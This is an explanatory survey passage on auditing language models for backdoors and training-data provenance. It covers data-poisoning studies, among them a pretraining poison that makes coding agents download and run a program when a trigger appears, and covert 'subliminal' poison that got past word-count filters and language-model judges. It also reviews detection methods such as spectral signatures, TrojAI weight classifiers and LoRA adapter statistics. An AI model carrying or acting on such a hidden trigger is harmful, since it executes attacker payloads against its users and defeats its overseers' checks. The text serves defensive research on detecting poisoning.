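By the original measure, Phi was more similar to GLM than Solar was. Sionic AI withdrew its conclusion but added that LayerNorm weights alone can neither prove nor rule out that one model derives from another. A comparison with a few unrelated models before publication would have prevented the accusation. *modelDNA* is designed to avoid false accusations, which its developers consider the worst mistake such a tool can make. It gives no verdict in doubtful cases and prints typical scores of unrelated models next to each result.

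### From a weight difference back to the text

If the auditor has both the base model and the fine-tuned model, the difference between their weights, ΔW, is the total change made by fine-tuning. It can also help expose a backdoor. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to infer the fine-tuning text from ΔW. Their method, SELECT, searches a large public collection for texts that would have changed the base model in a similar way, but does not reconstruct any text.

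For each candidate text, the method computes the gradient, which shows how training on that text would move the weights. It then picks texts one at a time so that their combined movement points in the direction of ΔW. Suppose a model has only two weights and ΔW is (5, 4). Texts A and B are nearly the same and would move the weights by (3, 1) and (3, 0.9), while text C would move them by (1, 3). A and B each match the direction of ΔW better than C, but together they give (6, 1.9), which mostly moves the first weight. A and C together give (4, 4), which is much closer to the direction of ΔW. Picking the best individual matches did worse than random choice in most tests, probably because it selected many similar texts.

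SELECT gets ΔW from the files alone, but the method as a whole is dynamic because it requires running models. It runs the base model on every candidate text to compute gradients, and it also runs blends of the base and fine-tuned weights as substitutes for unpublished checkpoints. For classifiers, the suspect model itself has to label the candidate texts.

To evaluate it, the team trained new models on the chosen texts. In the classification tests, the suspect was a GPT-2 model with 355 million weights, fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, and the method chose 1,000 passages out of 10,000 from Wikipedia. The table gives the accuracy of the new models:

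| Task | Random passages | SELECT | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| Encyclopedia categories (DBPedia) | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 55% | 64% | 81% |

The team also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models to continue ordinary text, and measured perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that a model is as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens. With the 3-billion-weight model, SELECT's texts led to a perplexity of 2.3, random texts to 3.3 and the real data to 2.0. (The paper is inconsistent about which of its two collections, web pages or Wikipedia passages, was the real data here.)

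These scores show that the chosen texts are good substitutes for the training data, but not that they closely resemble it. In the Llama test, the vocabulary of SELECT's texts overlapped with that of the real data by 85.0%, compared with 85.1% for random texts. A substitute is enough for a competitor who wants to imitate a model, but an auditor wants to know what the developer actually used. In an experiment more relevant to auditors, the team mixed the real training data into the public collection. The larger the real data's share of the collection, the closer the selected texts were to it. The paper suggests that someone might locate leaked training data in this way, but it gives no false positive rate for identifying a particular text as training data.

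A newer idea is to give the weights to a capable language model and ask what the network was trained on. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small language models, one trained on Python code, one on Japanese in Latin letters and one on English. Claude answered "English" in all 15 attempts, so it was right only about the English model. Kundu was replicating a study by Takehi and colleagues, in which GPT-6 Astra named the language correctly in all six attempts on a similar set of models. The two studies used different networks, and the earlier one had no controls for guessing. Claude did recognise some mechanisms inside the networks, such as attention heads that copy earlier text, but auditors shouldn't yet rely on a language model to identify training data from weights.

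### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in the training data. The tester runs the model on the text and records the probability of each token. If the model predicts the text unusually well, perhaps compared with a second model, the tester concludes that the text was probably in the training set. This is a dynamic test, and it does not always need the weights, since some online services report probabilities.

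A model can predict a text well without having been trained on it. For example, a standard contract clause is easy to predict if the training data contained hundreds like it, even if the data did not include that contract. It is also possible that an unusual text that appeared only once among trillions of training tokens has almost no measurable effect on the model.

In a 2024 study by Duan and colleagues, cited by Hayase and colleagues, many membership inference methods did little better than guessing when the developer had removed duplicates from the training data, as most now do. In September 2025, *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* still described confident membership inference on commercial models as generally considered impractical. Its own result with Chinese tokens is an exception, but the method works only for the few strings that happen to be rare tokens in the model's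 vocabulary.

If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, as in the German case about song lyrics, that is much stronger evidence that the passage was in the training data than if the model only assigns it a high probability, but models reproduce few texts this way.

### Which legal questions could this settle?

Lineage tests could settle more than the other methods in this section. If a company says it trained a model from scratch, but a sound test gives a tiny p-value for a match with an older model, the company's claim is almost certainly false, unless the older model is the copy. That result could help decide whether the company broke the older model's licence, which is one of the uses Zhu and colleagues propose, or whether it was eligible for a programme like the one Upstage entered. The p-value does not show which model was copied, so a court would also need release dates or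 training records, and would still have to decide whether the licence allowed the use. A high p-value is weaker evidence that the models are unrelated, because a copier may have shuffled the neurons or trained on the older model's answers.

Tokenizer estimates are more useful for deciding what to ask a developer than for establishing what a model was trained on. If a developer's public summary mentions no books but the tokenizer's training text appears to have been 20% books, a regulator has a good reason to ask for the data. The developer could reply that someone else built the tokenizer, or that the model was trained on different text, and either could be true. The estimate also doesn't show which books were used or whether the developer paid for them. Rare tokens can prove that a phrase was in the data, but not that the developer copied it from a particular site.

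Copyright claims usually depend on whether a developer used a particular work, and the weights are least helpful for establishing this. The Hungarian publisher's case against Google lacked proof of training, and the weights are unlikely to supply it. SELECT could at best find articles with a similar effect on a model, and it would need the model from before the training in question. Membership inference is too unreliable to prove that the articles were used. The publisher would need Google's training data or records, or answers in which Gemini reproduces the articles.

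## Can poisoned documents be found in a training set?

An auditor who has the training data can search it for poison directly. Existing methods are good at finding crude poison in small datasets. They do much worse when a few hundred poisoned documents are scattered among hundreds of millions, or when the poison reads like ordinary text.

### How few documents are enough

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data, commonly 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens of poison, which few attackers could place. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than the percentage.

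They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data and ran each set-up three times, for 72 models in total. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. The payload was harmless, since the model would only write gibberish.

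The team measured success by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough for the attack to succeed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

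Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make this work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

Anthropic limits its finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour, so the figure of 250 is not a general threshold. The team put the poison directly into the training data without having to get it past a filter. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive the full training that turns a raw model into an assistant, but in a simplified version of that training, a few thousand clean examples almost eliminated the language-switching backdoor in a model with 6.9 billion weights.

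Other evidence on whether poisoning survives later training is mixed. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. Three of the four behaviours they planted were still measurable after alignment training. But in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), training on clean preference data deactivated a backdoor planted in the preceding fine-tuning stage.

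### A more dangerous payload

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned pretraining data to make models issue a potentially damaging command, which downloads and runs a program from a fixed web address. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The three later stages of training used clean data.

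With about 500,000 poisoned documents (0.1% of the training data), the largest agent issued the command in response to 92.7% of requests that mentioned a folder with "anthropic" in its path. A request counted if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. When the trigger was an odd string of punctuation, the figure was 10.5%. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the punctuation trigger worked on 1.4% of requests, a result from a single training run. On ordinary requests, the poisoned models almost never issued the command and were as capable as clean ones.

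Teaching a model this behaviour reliably therefore seems to take far more than 250 documents, at least in models of this size. Larger models may need fewer, since the folder trigger's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. But the largest has less than a third as many weights as the 13-billion-weight model in the earlier study, and frontier models are far larger than either.

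Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of poison, and the less conspicuous kind was more effective. It consisted of ordinary-looking technical documents that mentioned the rule as a fact. The other kind imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. With the folder trigger, these imitation conversations worked on only 3.2% of requests.

### Searching for suspicious text

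An auditor can search for a fixed trigger because it has to appear in many poisoned documents, followed by the payload each time. A program can list phrases that are much more common in the dataset than in a trusted collection, then check whether unusual text follows them. Suppose that "violet harbour" occurs in 260 documents and gibberish follows it in 250 of them, while only one document in 10,000 contains gibberish overall. Gibberish is then about 9,600 times as likely in documents with the phrase as in the dataset as a whole. But harmless phrases can produce the same pattern. In archived emails, for example, the line that introduces an encoded attachment almost always comes before a block of unreadable characters.

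*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler filter that only compares word counts with those in a reference dataset. On a published dataset that used an invented word as the trigger, the filter caught every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones. A language model that first looked for suspicious themes and then reviewed each example also caught every poisoned example, but it flagged 6% of the clean ones.

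Likelihood filters use a language model to find text that is hard to predict. They should easily catch the gibberish in the 250-document study. Its tokens were drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000, so no model could predict them with a perplexity much below 200,000. But the web also contains a lot of harmless text that is hard to predict, such as tables, serial numbers and bad scans. And these filters are unlikely to flag a well-written document that states a false rule.

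Developers already run quality filters on web data, and these remove some poison by accident. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They replaced comments in archived pages with their own text and processed the pages with the tools behind an open training set:

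- 3.4% of all pages had comments
- the software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments
- the filters for format, language and quality passed 5.5% of the pages that were left.

Multiplying these gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training set. The filters greatly reduce the amount of poison, but they do not specifically detect it. They passed 5.5% of the poisoned pages and only slightly more, 7.2%, of the same kind of pages with their original comments.

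Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In the same study, rewriting removed unnatural poison such as gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived.

### What happens with 300 million documents

The 260 billion tokens in the largest experiment by Souly and colleagues would make about 300 million documents if the average document had 870 tokens. Suppose a filter catches all 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the clean ones. It returns

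300,000,000 × 0.001 = 300,000

clean documents along with the 250 poisoned ones, so about one flag in 1,200 is correct. Someone who spent a minute on each would need 5,000 hours to read them all. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 1.2 million. The language-model reviewer in *Phantom Transfer* flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, which at this scale would be more than 23 million documents.

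A developer can delete the flagged documents without reading them, since losing 0.1% of the training data hardly matters. Missed poison is therefore a bigger problem for developers than false alarms. A filter that catches 90% of the poison would leave 25 of the 250 documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor. But an attacker who expects such a filter can plant 2,500, so that 250 remain. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to catch nearly all the poison, which is difficult when it looks like normal text. An outside auditor who wants to show that someone poisoned a dataset still has to find the 250 documents among the false alarms.

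Grouping the flagged documents helps because the poisoned ones share a trigger, a payload or both, while the 300,000 false alarms will have many different causes. In the agent experiment, the folder paths varied but the command always used the same web address, so an auditor could look for one address that recurs in otherwise unrelated documents. This search would not work for a payload without a fixed string.

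Few public datasets contain known poison at a realistic scale. *Gaperon* (2025) presents a family of English and French models with harmless triggers deliberately added to their pretraining data. The triggers make the models switch language, and researchers can use the models to test detection methods.

### Clustering and spectral signatures

Other methods use a model's internal representation of each document. If the model has learned a backdoor, poisoned examples may share an internal feature that clean examples lack. Clustering methods sort the representations into groups and flag a small, separate group as suspicious.

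*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) introduced a method that gives every example a score. It works as follows:

1. Run a model over each example i and record its representation hᵢ, a list of numbers from one of the model's layers.
2. Calculate the average representation, μ, and subtract it from each one.
3. Put the results in a matrix, one row per example, and find v, the direction of length 1 that belongs to the matrix's largest singular value. The centred representations vary most along this direction.
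4. Score each example by its squared projection on that direction, sᵢ = ((hᵢ − μ) · v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and retrain the model.

For example, four clean documents might have representations (2, 1), (2, 3), (1, 2) and (3, 2), and a poisoned one (7, 2). The average is (3, 2). Subtracting it from each representation gives (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (4, 0). These vary most along the first coordinate, so v = (1, 0). The clean documents score 1, 1, 4 and 0, and the poisoned one scores 16.

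The method always runs a model over the data. The original version uses the model trained on the suspect dataset, which makes the test dynamic. An auditor can keep the audit static by using a separate model, but that model has not learned the backdoor and may represent poisoned and clean examples similarly.

In the original experiments on image classifiers, the method often removed all the poisoned examples. After retraining, the error rate on inputs with the trigger was within one percentage point of a clean network's. The method examined each class separately. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the same steps to models of computer code, again one label at a time. Pretraining text has no such labels, so the auditor would have to compare documents as different as recipes and court rulings all at once.

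Rare poison is also unlikely to determine the top direction. If poisoned documents make up a share ε of the data and lie at a distance D from the clean average, they add about εD² to the variance along their direction. This must exceed σ², the largest variance among clean documents, so D must be greater than σ/√ε. With 250 poisoned documents in 300 million, 1/√ε is about 1,100, so the poison would have to lie about 1,100 standard deviations from the clean average. Otherwise, the top direction will reflect something like the difference between English and code. Splitting the data into small groups of similar documents before scoring would help if the poison ended up in one group, but an attacker can spread it over many subjects.

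Results on text are poor even for small datasets. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three text anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on poisoned fine-tuning data. The detectors examined the instructions, the responses or both. Most configurations found no poisoned examples.

### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

If someone has already seen a backdoor triggered, the developer can look for the training examples that created it. Data attribution methods estimate how much each example contributed to a particular answer. Many of them use an example's gradient to check whether training on that example makes the answer more likely.

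*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested several methods on 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 250 of which were poisoned. Its method, which uses gradients of the model's internal representations, found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. The usual gradient methods did badly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar.

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) reports a much weaker result for a conditional backdoor. It measures average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and roughly equals the share of poisoned examples for a random one. In one set of tests, the best method scored 0.296, compared with 0.105 for random ranking, and about a third of the examples in the top 5% of its list were poisoned. That score came from tracing the margin between the possible answers. Tracing the loss on the whole response instead gave 0.095, which is no better than chance.

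Tracing is a dynamic test that needs a prompt that sets off the backdoor, so it can help an investigation only after someone has found such a prompt. It also takes a lot of computation for pretraining data, since calculating a gradient for every document requires about as much as training on the whole dataset once.

### Poison that looks harmless

Most of these methods assume that poisoned text looks different from clean text. Research on subliminal learning shows that this assumption can fail. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes developed a preference for cats too, though nothing in its training data mentioned them.

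A backdoor can spread in this way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher model to answer in French if the prompt contained a female name. A student model trained on the teacher's number sequences answered 23.5% of prompts with female names in French, and none of those with male names. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step, and a text dataset does not contain these probabilities. Another version used only the text, but needed 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000.

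The effect is strongest when teacher and student come from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires the two models to share their starting weights, and notes that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal.

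Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, show that transfer does not require shared starting weights. They ran thousands of tests on small models, in which a student passed if it preferred the animal more strongly than every control did. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students passed, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% passed, with a typical gain of 0.8 points. Transfer also occurred between models of different sizes and designs, and without LoRA. When tests find no transfer between unrelated models, the effect may therefore be present but very weak.

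Tang and colleagues also found a possible clue for auditors in how often each number appears. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in the Pythia models. An auditor with normal output from the same teacher could compare its number frequencies with those in the suspect data. In larger OLMo models, however, only 5% to 36% of the transfer remained, so most of the signal was not in the frequencies.

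*Phantom Transfer* applies the idea to ordinary text. Draganov and colleagues told a teacher model to favour a person, country or religion while giving short answers to everyday instructions, then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target. The remaining answers were unremarkable, such as a temperature conversion or a definition of an API, but student models from other families still picked up the preference. After training on answers from a Gemma 3 teacher told to favour Reagan, Qwen3-14B named Reagan as its favourite in 96% of tests and Llama 3.1 8B in 74%. Gemma 4 12B did so in only 6%.

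The filters that had caught the invented trigger word failed on this data. The table shows the share of examples that each filter flagged. For the covert poison, it gives the range across four targets. The informed filters had access to details of the attack or a clean copy of the dataset for comparison.

| Filter | Invented trigger word | Clean data | Covert poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100% | 3.6% | 4.1–5.1% |
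| Word counts, informed | – | – | 4.3–5.4% |
| Language-model judge | 100% | 7.8% | 0.1–1.2% |
| Language-model judge, informed | – | – | 1.4–5.8% |

The filters flagged covert poison about as often as clean text, or less often. Having another model paraphrase every answer had mixed effects. For GPT-4.1 mini, it cut the success rate of the pro-Reagan data from 78% to 24% but made the pro-UK data more effective.

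Spectral signatures and clustering also failed to stop the attack, but the test was unfair because every example in the main datasets was poisoned, leaving no clean majority for the poison to stand out from. The backdoor version is a better test of filtering because half its examples were clean. It made models favour Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan, and neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing stopped it.

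Covert poison has to make up a large share of the data to work, though. In *Phantom Transfer*, 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in 10,000, so the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. An attacker who can only get 250 documents into a web crawl could not use this method. The danger is greater for a developer who fine-tunes on a dataset that someone else generated with a language model.

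### What provenance adds

Even when a document's text shows no sign of poisoning, an auditor can ask who wrote it and who could have changed it. For web data, Graf and colleagues suggest treating readers' comments separately from a page's main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find newly added text. These measures work even if the poisoned text looks normal, but they also remove useful discussions and can't make a source completely safe. An earlier study cited by Souly and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text that developers take from Wikipedia.

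For text written by a model, the records should name the model, its version, its instructions and whoever ran it. Subliminal learning makes the base model especially important, because the risk is greatest when the data comes from a model with the same base model as the one being trained. Using a different base model reduces that risk, but the results with everyday instructions show that it does not remove it. A developer who doubts a supplier can keep the prompts and generate new answers with a trusted model. This discards anything hidden in the old answers but leaves any poison in the prompts, and the backdoor version of *Phantom Transfer* had poison in both.

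Once one poisoned document is found, an auditor can also use provenance records to find everything else from the same account, website or supplier, including documents that no filter flagged, and to check which models used that material. This works only if the developer kept the link between each document and its source, and many datasets lose that link during merging, cleaning or rewriting.

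## Can statistics of the weights tell a backdoored model from a clean one?

An auditor who has only the weights can compare them with the weights of other models, some clean and some with known backdoors. Classifiers trained on the weights of such models are often very accurate on new models from the same training process, but much less reliable when the suspect model is larger or was trained with different settings.

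### Learning from known examples

Nobody can say in advance what a backdoor looks like in a file of weights, so most detectors learn it from examples:

1. Train many models on similar tasks and plant backdoors in some of them.
2. Summarise each model's weights in a short list of numbers, called features.
3. Train a classifier to separate the clean models from the backdoored ones by their features.
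4. Compute the same features for the suspect model and let the classifier score it.

The largest test of this approach was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. From 2020, research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had never seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the features the teams used. These typically included the smallest, largest and average weight in each matrix, the spread of the weights, and the singular values.

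One TrojAI method can work without examples, but only for models that sort inputs into classes. The last layer of such a model has a row of weights for each class, and it usually multiplies these by numbers that are never negative. If a trigger has to push every kind of input into one class, training tends to make the weights in that class's row unusually large. Suppose the rows of a five-class model add up to 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3 and 6.4. Dixon's Q test, a standard check for a single outlier, divides the gap between the outlier and its nearest neighbour by the full range:

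Q = (6.4 − 2.3) / (6.4 − 1.8) = 0.89.

For five values, a test statistic above 0.71 is significant at the 5% level, so the fifth class would be suspicious. The test is less suited to a language model, which has a row for every token and whose payload may be a whole sentence.

### Why the order of neurons must not matter

Reordering a model's neurons does not change what it computes, so someone who has planted a backdoor can shuffle them to confuse a detector. Even without an attacker, two models trained from different random starting weights have their neurons in unrelated orders, so the weight in row 7, column 12 may have a different function in each.

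Most detectors avoid the problem by using features that do not depend on order. For example, the lists (0.2, −0.5, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.2, −0.5) have the same average, maximum and spread. Reordering the rows or columns of a matrix also leaves its singular values unchanged.

These summaries discard much information, so a team at the research institute SRI built a neural network that reads the raw weights but gives the same output whatever their order. On models that recognise malicious PDF files, the network had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for a version given only summaries of the weights and singular values. But its intermediate results for ten matrices of 1,000 × 1,000 weights did not fit into 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, and a single matrix in a language model is often larger than all ten together.

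### TrojAI's results

A team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) combined simple weight statistics with a standard classifier. The table shows the team's results in seven rounds of the programme. "Malware" in the table means that the audited models were malware detectors.

| Round | Task of the audited models | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware I | 0.99 | 0.15 |
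| 13 | Finding objects in images | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 15 | Answering questions about a text | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 17 | Malware II | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 18 | Malware III | 0.72 | 0.97 |

Cross-entropy measures how good a detector's probabilities are. Lower is better, and confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A detector that gave every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor would score ln 2, or about 0.69. In round 18 the ICSI detector did worse than that, although its AUC was well above guessing. It ranked the models somewhat better than chance but was sometimes very sure of a wrong answer, so an auditor would have been better off ignoring its probabilities than taking them at face value.

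The method took only 9 to 50 minutes to process all the models in most rounds, but object detection took 34 hours because the team computed singular values for very many matrices.

None of the weight-analysis results in the report are for large language models. The closest are for the question-answering models of round 15, where a detector reached an AUC of 0.95. That is encouraging, but the detector learned from labelled examples of the same kind of model.

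### Subtracting a reference model

Another TrojAI method uses every weight as a feature, rather than summaries of the weights. It can first subtract the weights of a reference model, so that the features mainly reflect what training changed. It then applies logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

A model has millions of weights, but the team had only about 120 to 290 example models per round, so it had to select a subset of the weights. It first tested each matrix separately and kept the 25 that best separated clean from backdoored models, then kept the 1,000 most informative weights from those matrices. The table gives the AUC with and without subtraction, and also after sorting the weights in each matrix by size, which removes any dependence on neuron order.

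| Task of the audited models | No reference | Reference subtracted | Subtracted and sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects (round 10) | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Recognising images (round 11) | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Finding objects (round 13) | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Reinforcement learning I | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answering questions | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Reinforcement learning II | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

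Subtraction helped in three rounds and made little difference in the others. Sorting made the question-answering result much worse. Most of the TrojAI models were fine-tuned from published models, so their neurons were probably still in the original order, and a weight's position carried information that sorting discarded.

Sorting had the opposite effect on models that started from random weights. In a separate 2022 competition, it raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for small networks that read handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for models that recognise traffic signs. For simple networks that classify pictures of clothing, 20 example models were enough to reach an AUC above 0.95, and the method still worked when the test models had a different trigger.

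For a fine-tune of a known base model, it is therefore better to leave the weights in place and subtract the base model's weights. An attacker could exploit this by shuffling the neurons, but the auditor might be able to undo the shuffle by matching each neuron to its counterpart in the base model, as lineage tests do.

### Why larger models are harder

Reese and colleagues report that detection got worse as models grew, even with the same dataset and type of trigger. They attribute this to large models having more room for a backdoor. A small model needs large changes to a few weights, while a large one can get the same effect from many tiny changes. If training spreads a change of fixed total length evenly over n weights, each weight moves in proportion to 1/√n. With 100 times as many weights, each moves only a tenth as far, so the change is harder to distinguish from ordinary variation.

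They warn against reading too much into the trend, because two other things change with size. Larger models yield more features, so the classifier needs more example models to avoid learning coincidences. For example, with 60 clean and 60 backdoored models, and 100 million weights that contain no information about backdoors, dozens of weights would still separate the two groups by chance with an AUC above 0.76 or below 0.24. Large and small models also often have different designs, and backdoors may be easier to detect in some designs than in others.

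The difficulty of the model's ordinary task may also matter. A network that needs all its capacity for that task has little left for a backdoor, so planting one should change the weights more visibly. A very large network with an easy task can hold a backdoor with less visible change, so a backdoor would be harder to detect in a large language model fine-tuned for a narrow purpose.

Detectors also adapt to the models they are trained on. The programme's evaluators took detectors of all kinds from three image-classification rounds and tested each on the models from the other two. One team's detector did well in its own round but poorly in the others, although all three rounds had the same basic task. Some teams' later detectors transferred better after training on more varied models.

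Weaker backdoors were not always much harder to find. The typical detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05 on question-answering models whose backdoors worked only some of the time. The effect was larger for language models, where four detectors that had been perfect on strong backdoors were much less consistent on 12 models with weaker ones, and the worst result was close to guessing. At least some of those four detectors probably searched for triggers by running the model, so these results are only weak evidence about weight statistics.

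### Natural trojans

A clean model can behave as if it had a backdoor because it has learned a misleading shortcut. TrojAI calls this a natural trojan. For example, a model that classifies aerial photographs may learn to label any place with a football pitch as a school. It may then mislabel a military base that has a pitch, and an army that knew this could disguise a base by building a pitch there, without tampering with the model.

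Some clean models could cause false alarms. Evaluators at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors misclassified. In nine of the first twelve rounds, these made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models. They tended to have had more adversarial training, which uses deliberately distorted inputs to make a model more robust. In one round on product reviews, half of them were trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 collections in use.

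An unusual training recipe therefore seems to make a clean model look suspicious, but the evaluators did not establish that shortcuts were the reason. They also tried to create triggers for clean models that recognise traffic signs, by optimising small patches to stick on the signs. Excluding patches that had rediscovered a planted trigger, none worked more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers almost always worked. The evaluators concluded that natural weaknesses had probably not distorted the programme's scores. No one has tested whether a detector's false alarms fall mainly on models with such weaknesses.

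### Five statistics for a LoRA adapter

LoRA adapters are a more promising target than whole models. The file contains only the change to the weights, so the auditor does not have to subtract anything, and there are few singular values to examine. An early detector for adapters, PEFTGuard (2025), trains a classifier on the adapter's parameters directly. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues instead compute five statistics for the change ΔW to each attention matrix:

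- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries and measures the overall size of the change
- the share of the largest singular value in the total
- the entropy of the singular values
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few are much larger than the rest.

For a change of rank r, the share is

E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ).

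The entropy uses the corresponding share πⱼ of every singular value:

H = −(π₁ ln π₁ + π₂ ln π₂ + … + πᵣ ln πᵣ).

Suppose one adapter's change has singular values 4, 3, 2 and 1, and another's has 7, 1, 1 and 1. Both lists add to 10. The first has a share E = 0.4 and an entropy H = 1.28, and the second has E = 0.7 and H = 0.94. A high E and a low H both mean that the change acts mostly along one direction. A simple rule linking a trigger to a payload should produce such a change, while an ordinary task needs several directions.

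An attention mechanism has four matrices. The query and key matrices determine which positions in the text to draw on, the value matrix extracts the information, and the output matrix writes it back into the running vector. The detector computes five statistics for each matrix, giving 20 features per adapter, then rescales the features so that they are comparable and feeds them to logistic regression. This takes little compute because the singular values of the full matrix can be found from a small r × r matrix.

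The team tested the detector on three base models with two or three billion weights: Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. For each base model, it trained 100 poisoned adapters and 400 clean ones, with the clean ones trained on eight datasets that included mathematics, programming and general instructions. It used these 500 adapters to train the classifier and choose a threshold, then ran the final test on another 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters. The detector classified all of them correctly for all three base models, but 50 clean adapters are too few to rule out a false positive rate of several per cent.

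The poisoned adapters varied very little. They used only two triggers, a rare token and the phrase "Important update:", and both appeared in the training examples as well as in the test. In the main experiment every adapter had rank 16 and changed the attention matrices of only the 21st layer, so the detector did not have to find the changed layer. The description of the data lists the clean adapters by dataset but the poisoned ones only by trigger. If the two groups also differed in their ordinary training task, the classifier may have learned part of that difference. A perfect score shows that the detector can recognise these two attacks in adapters made the same way, but not how it would do on an adapter from another source with an unknown trigger.

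No single statistic explains the result. Used alone, the largest singular value and the Frobenius norm had AUCs of only about 0.57 to 0.65. The best single statistic was the share for Qwen (0.83), kurtosis for Llama (0.98) and entropy for Gemma (0.82), and the most useful matrices also differed between models. Across 2,104 adapters for the three base models, the choice of base model affected the statistics more than poisoning did. An auditor therefore has to train a new classifier for each base model, which requires producing hundreds of adapters first.

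How well the two groups separated also depended on which layer the adapter changed. A score between 0 and 1 combined several measures of this separation. For rank-16 adapters, it was 0.27 for the third layer, 0.07 for the ninth and 0.79 for the 21st. Changing the rank had less effect.

### A statistic that worked on one model and failed on the next

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, by Travis Lelle, tests how changing the base model, the adapter's rank or the trigger affects a weight statistic. The adapters turn a Qwen model into a filter that labels users' messages as harmless or as attempts to manipulate an AI system. Backdoored adapters label an attack as harmless if it begins with a citation of a particular internet standard. On a 1.5-billion-weight model, adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones was enough to make the backdoor work every time, while accuracy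 on ordinary messages stayed at about 95%.

The adapters changed 196 matrices. For each, Lelle calculated the typical size of an entry in ΔW,

s = ‖ΔW‖ / √(inputs × outputs),

where ‖ΔW‖ is the Frobenius norm, and then measured how widely s varied across the 196 matrices. In a group of four clean and 30 poisoned adapters, every poisoned one had a higher value than every clean one. The margin was small: the highest clean value was 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ and the lowest poisoned value was 1.062 × 10⁻⁴, about 1% more.

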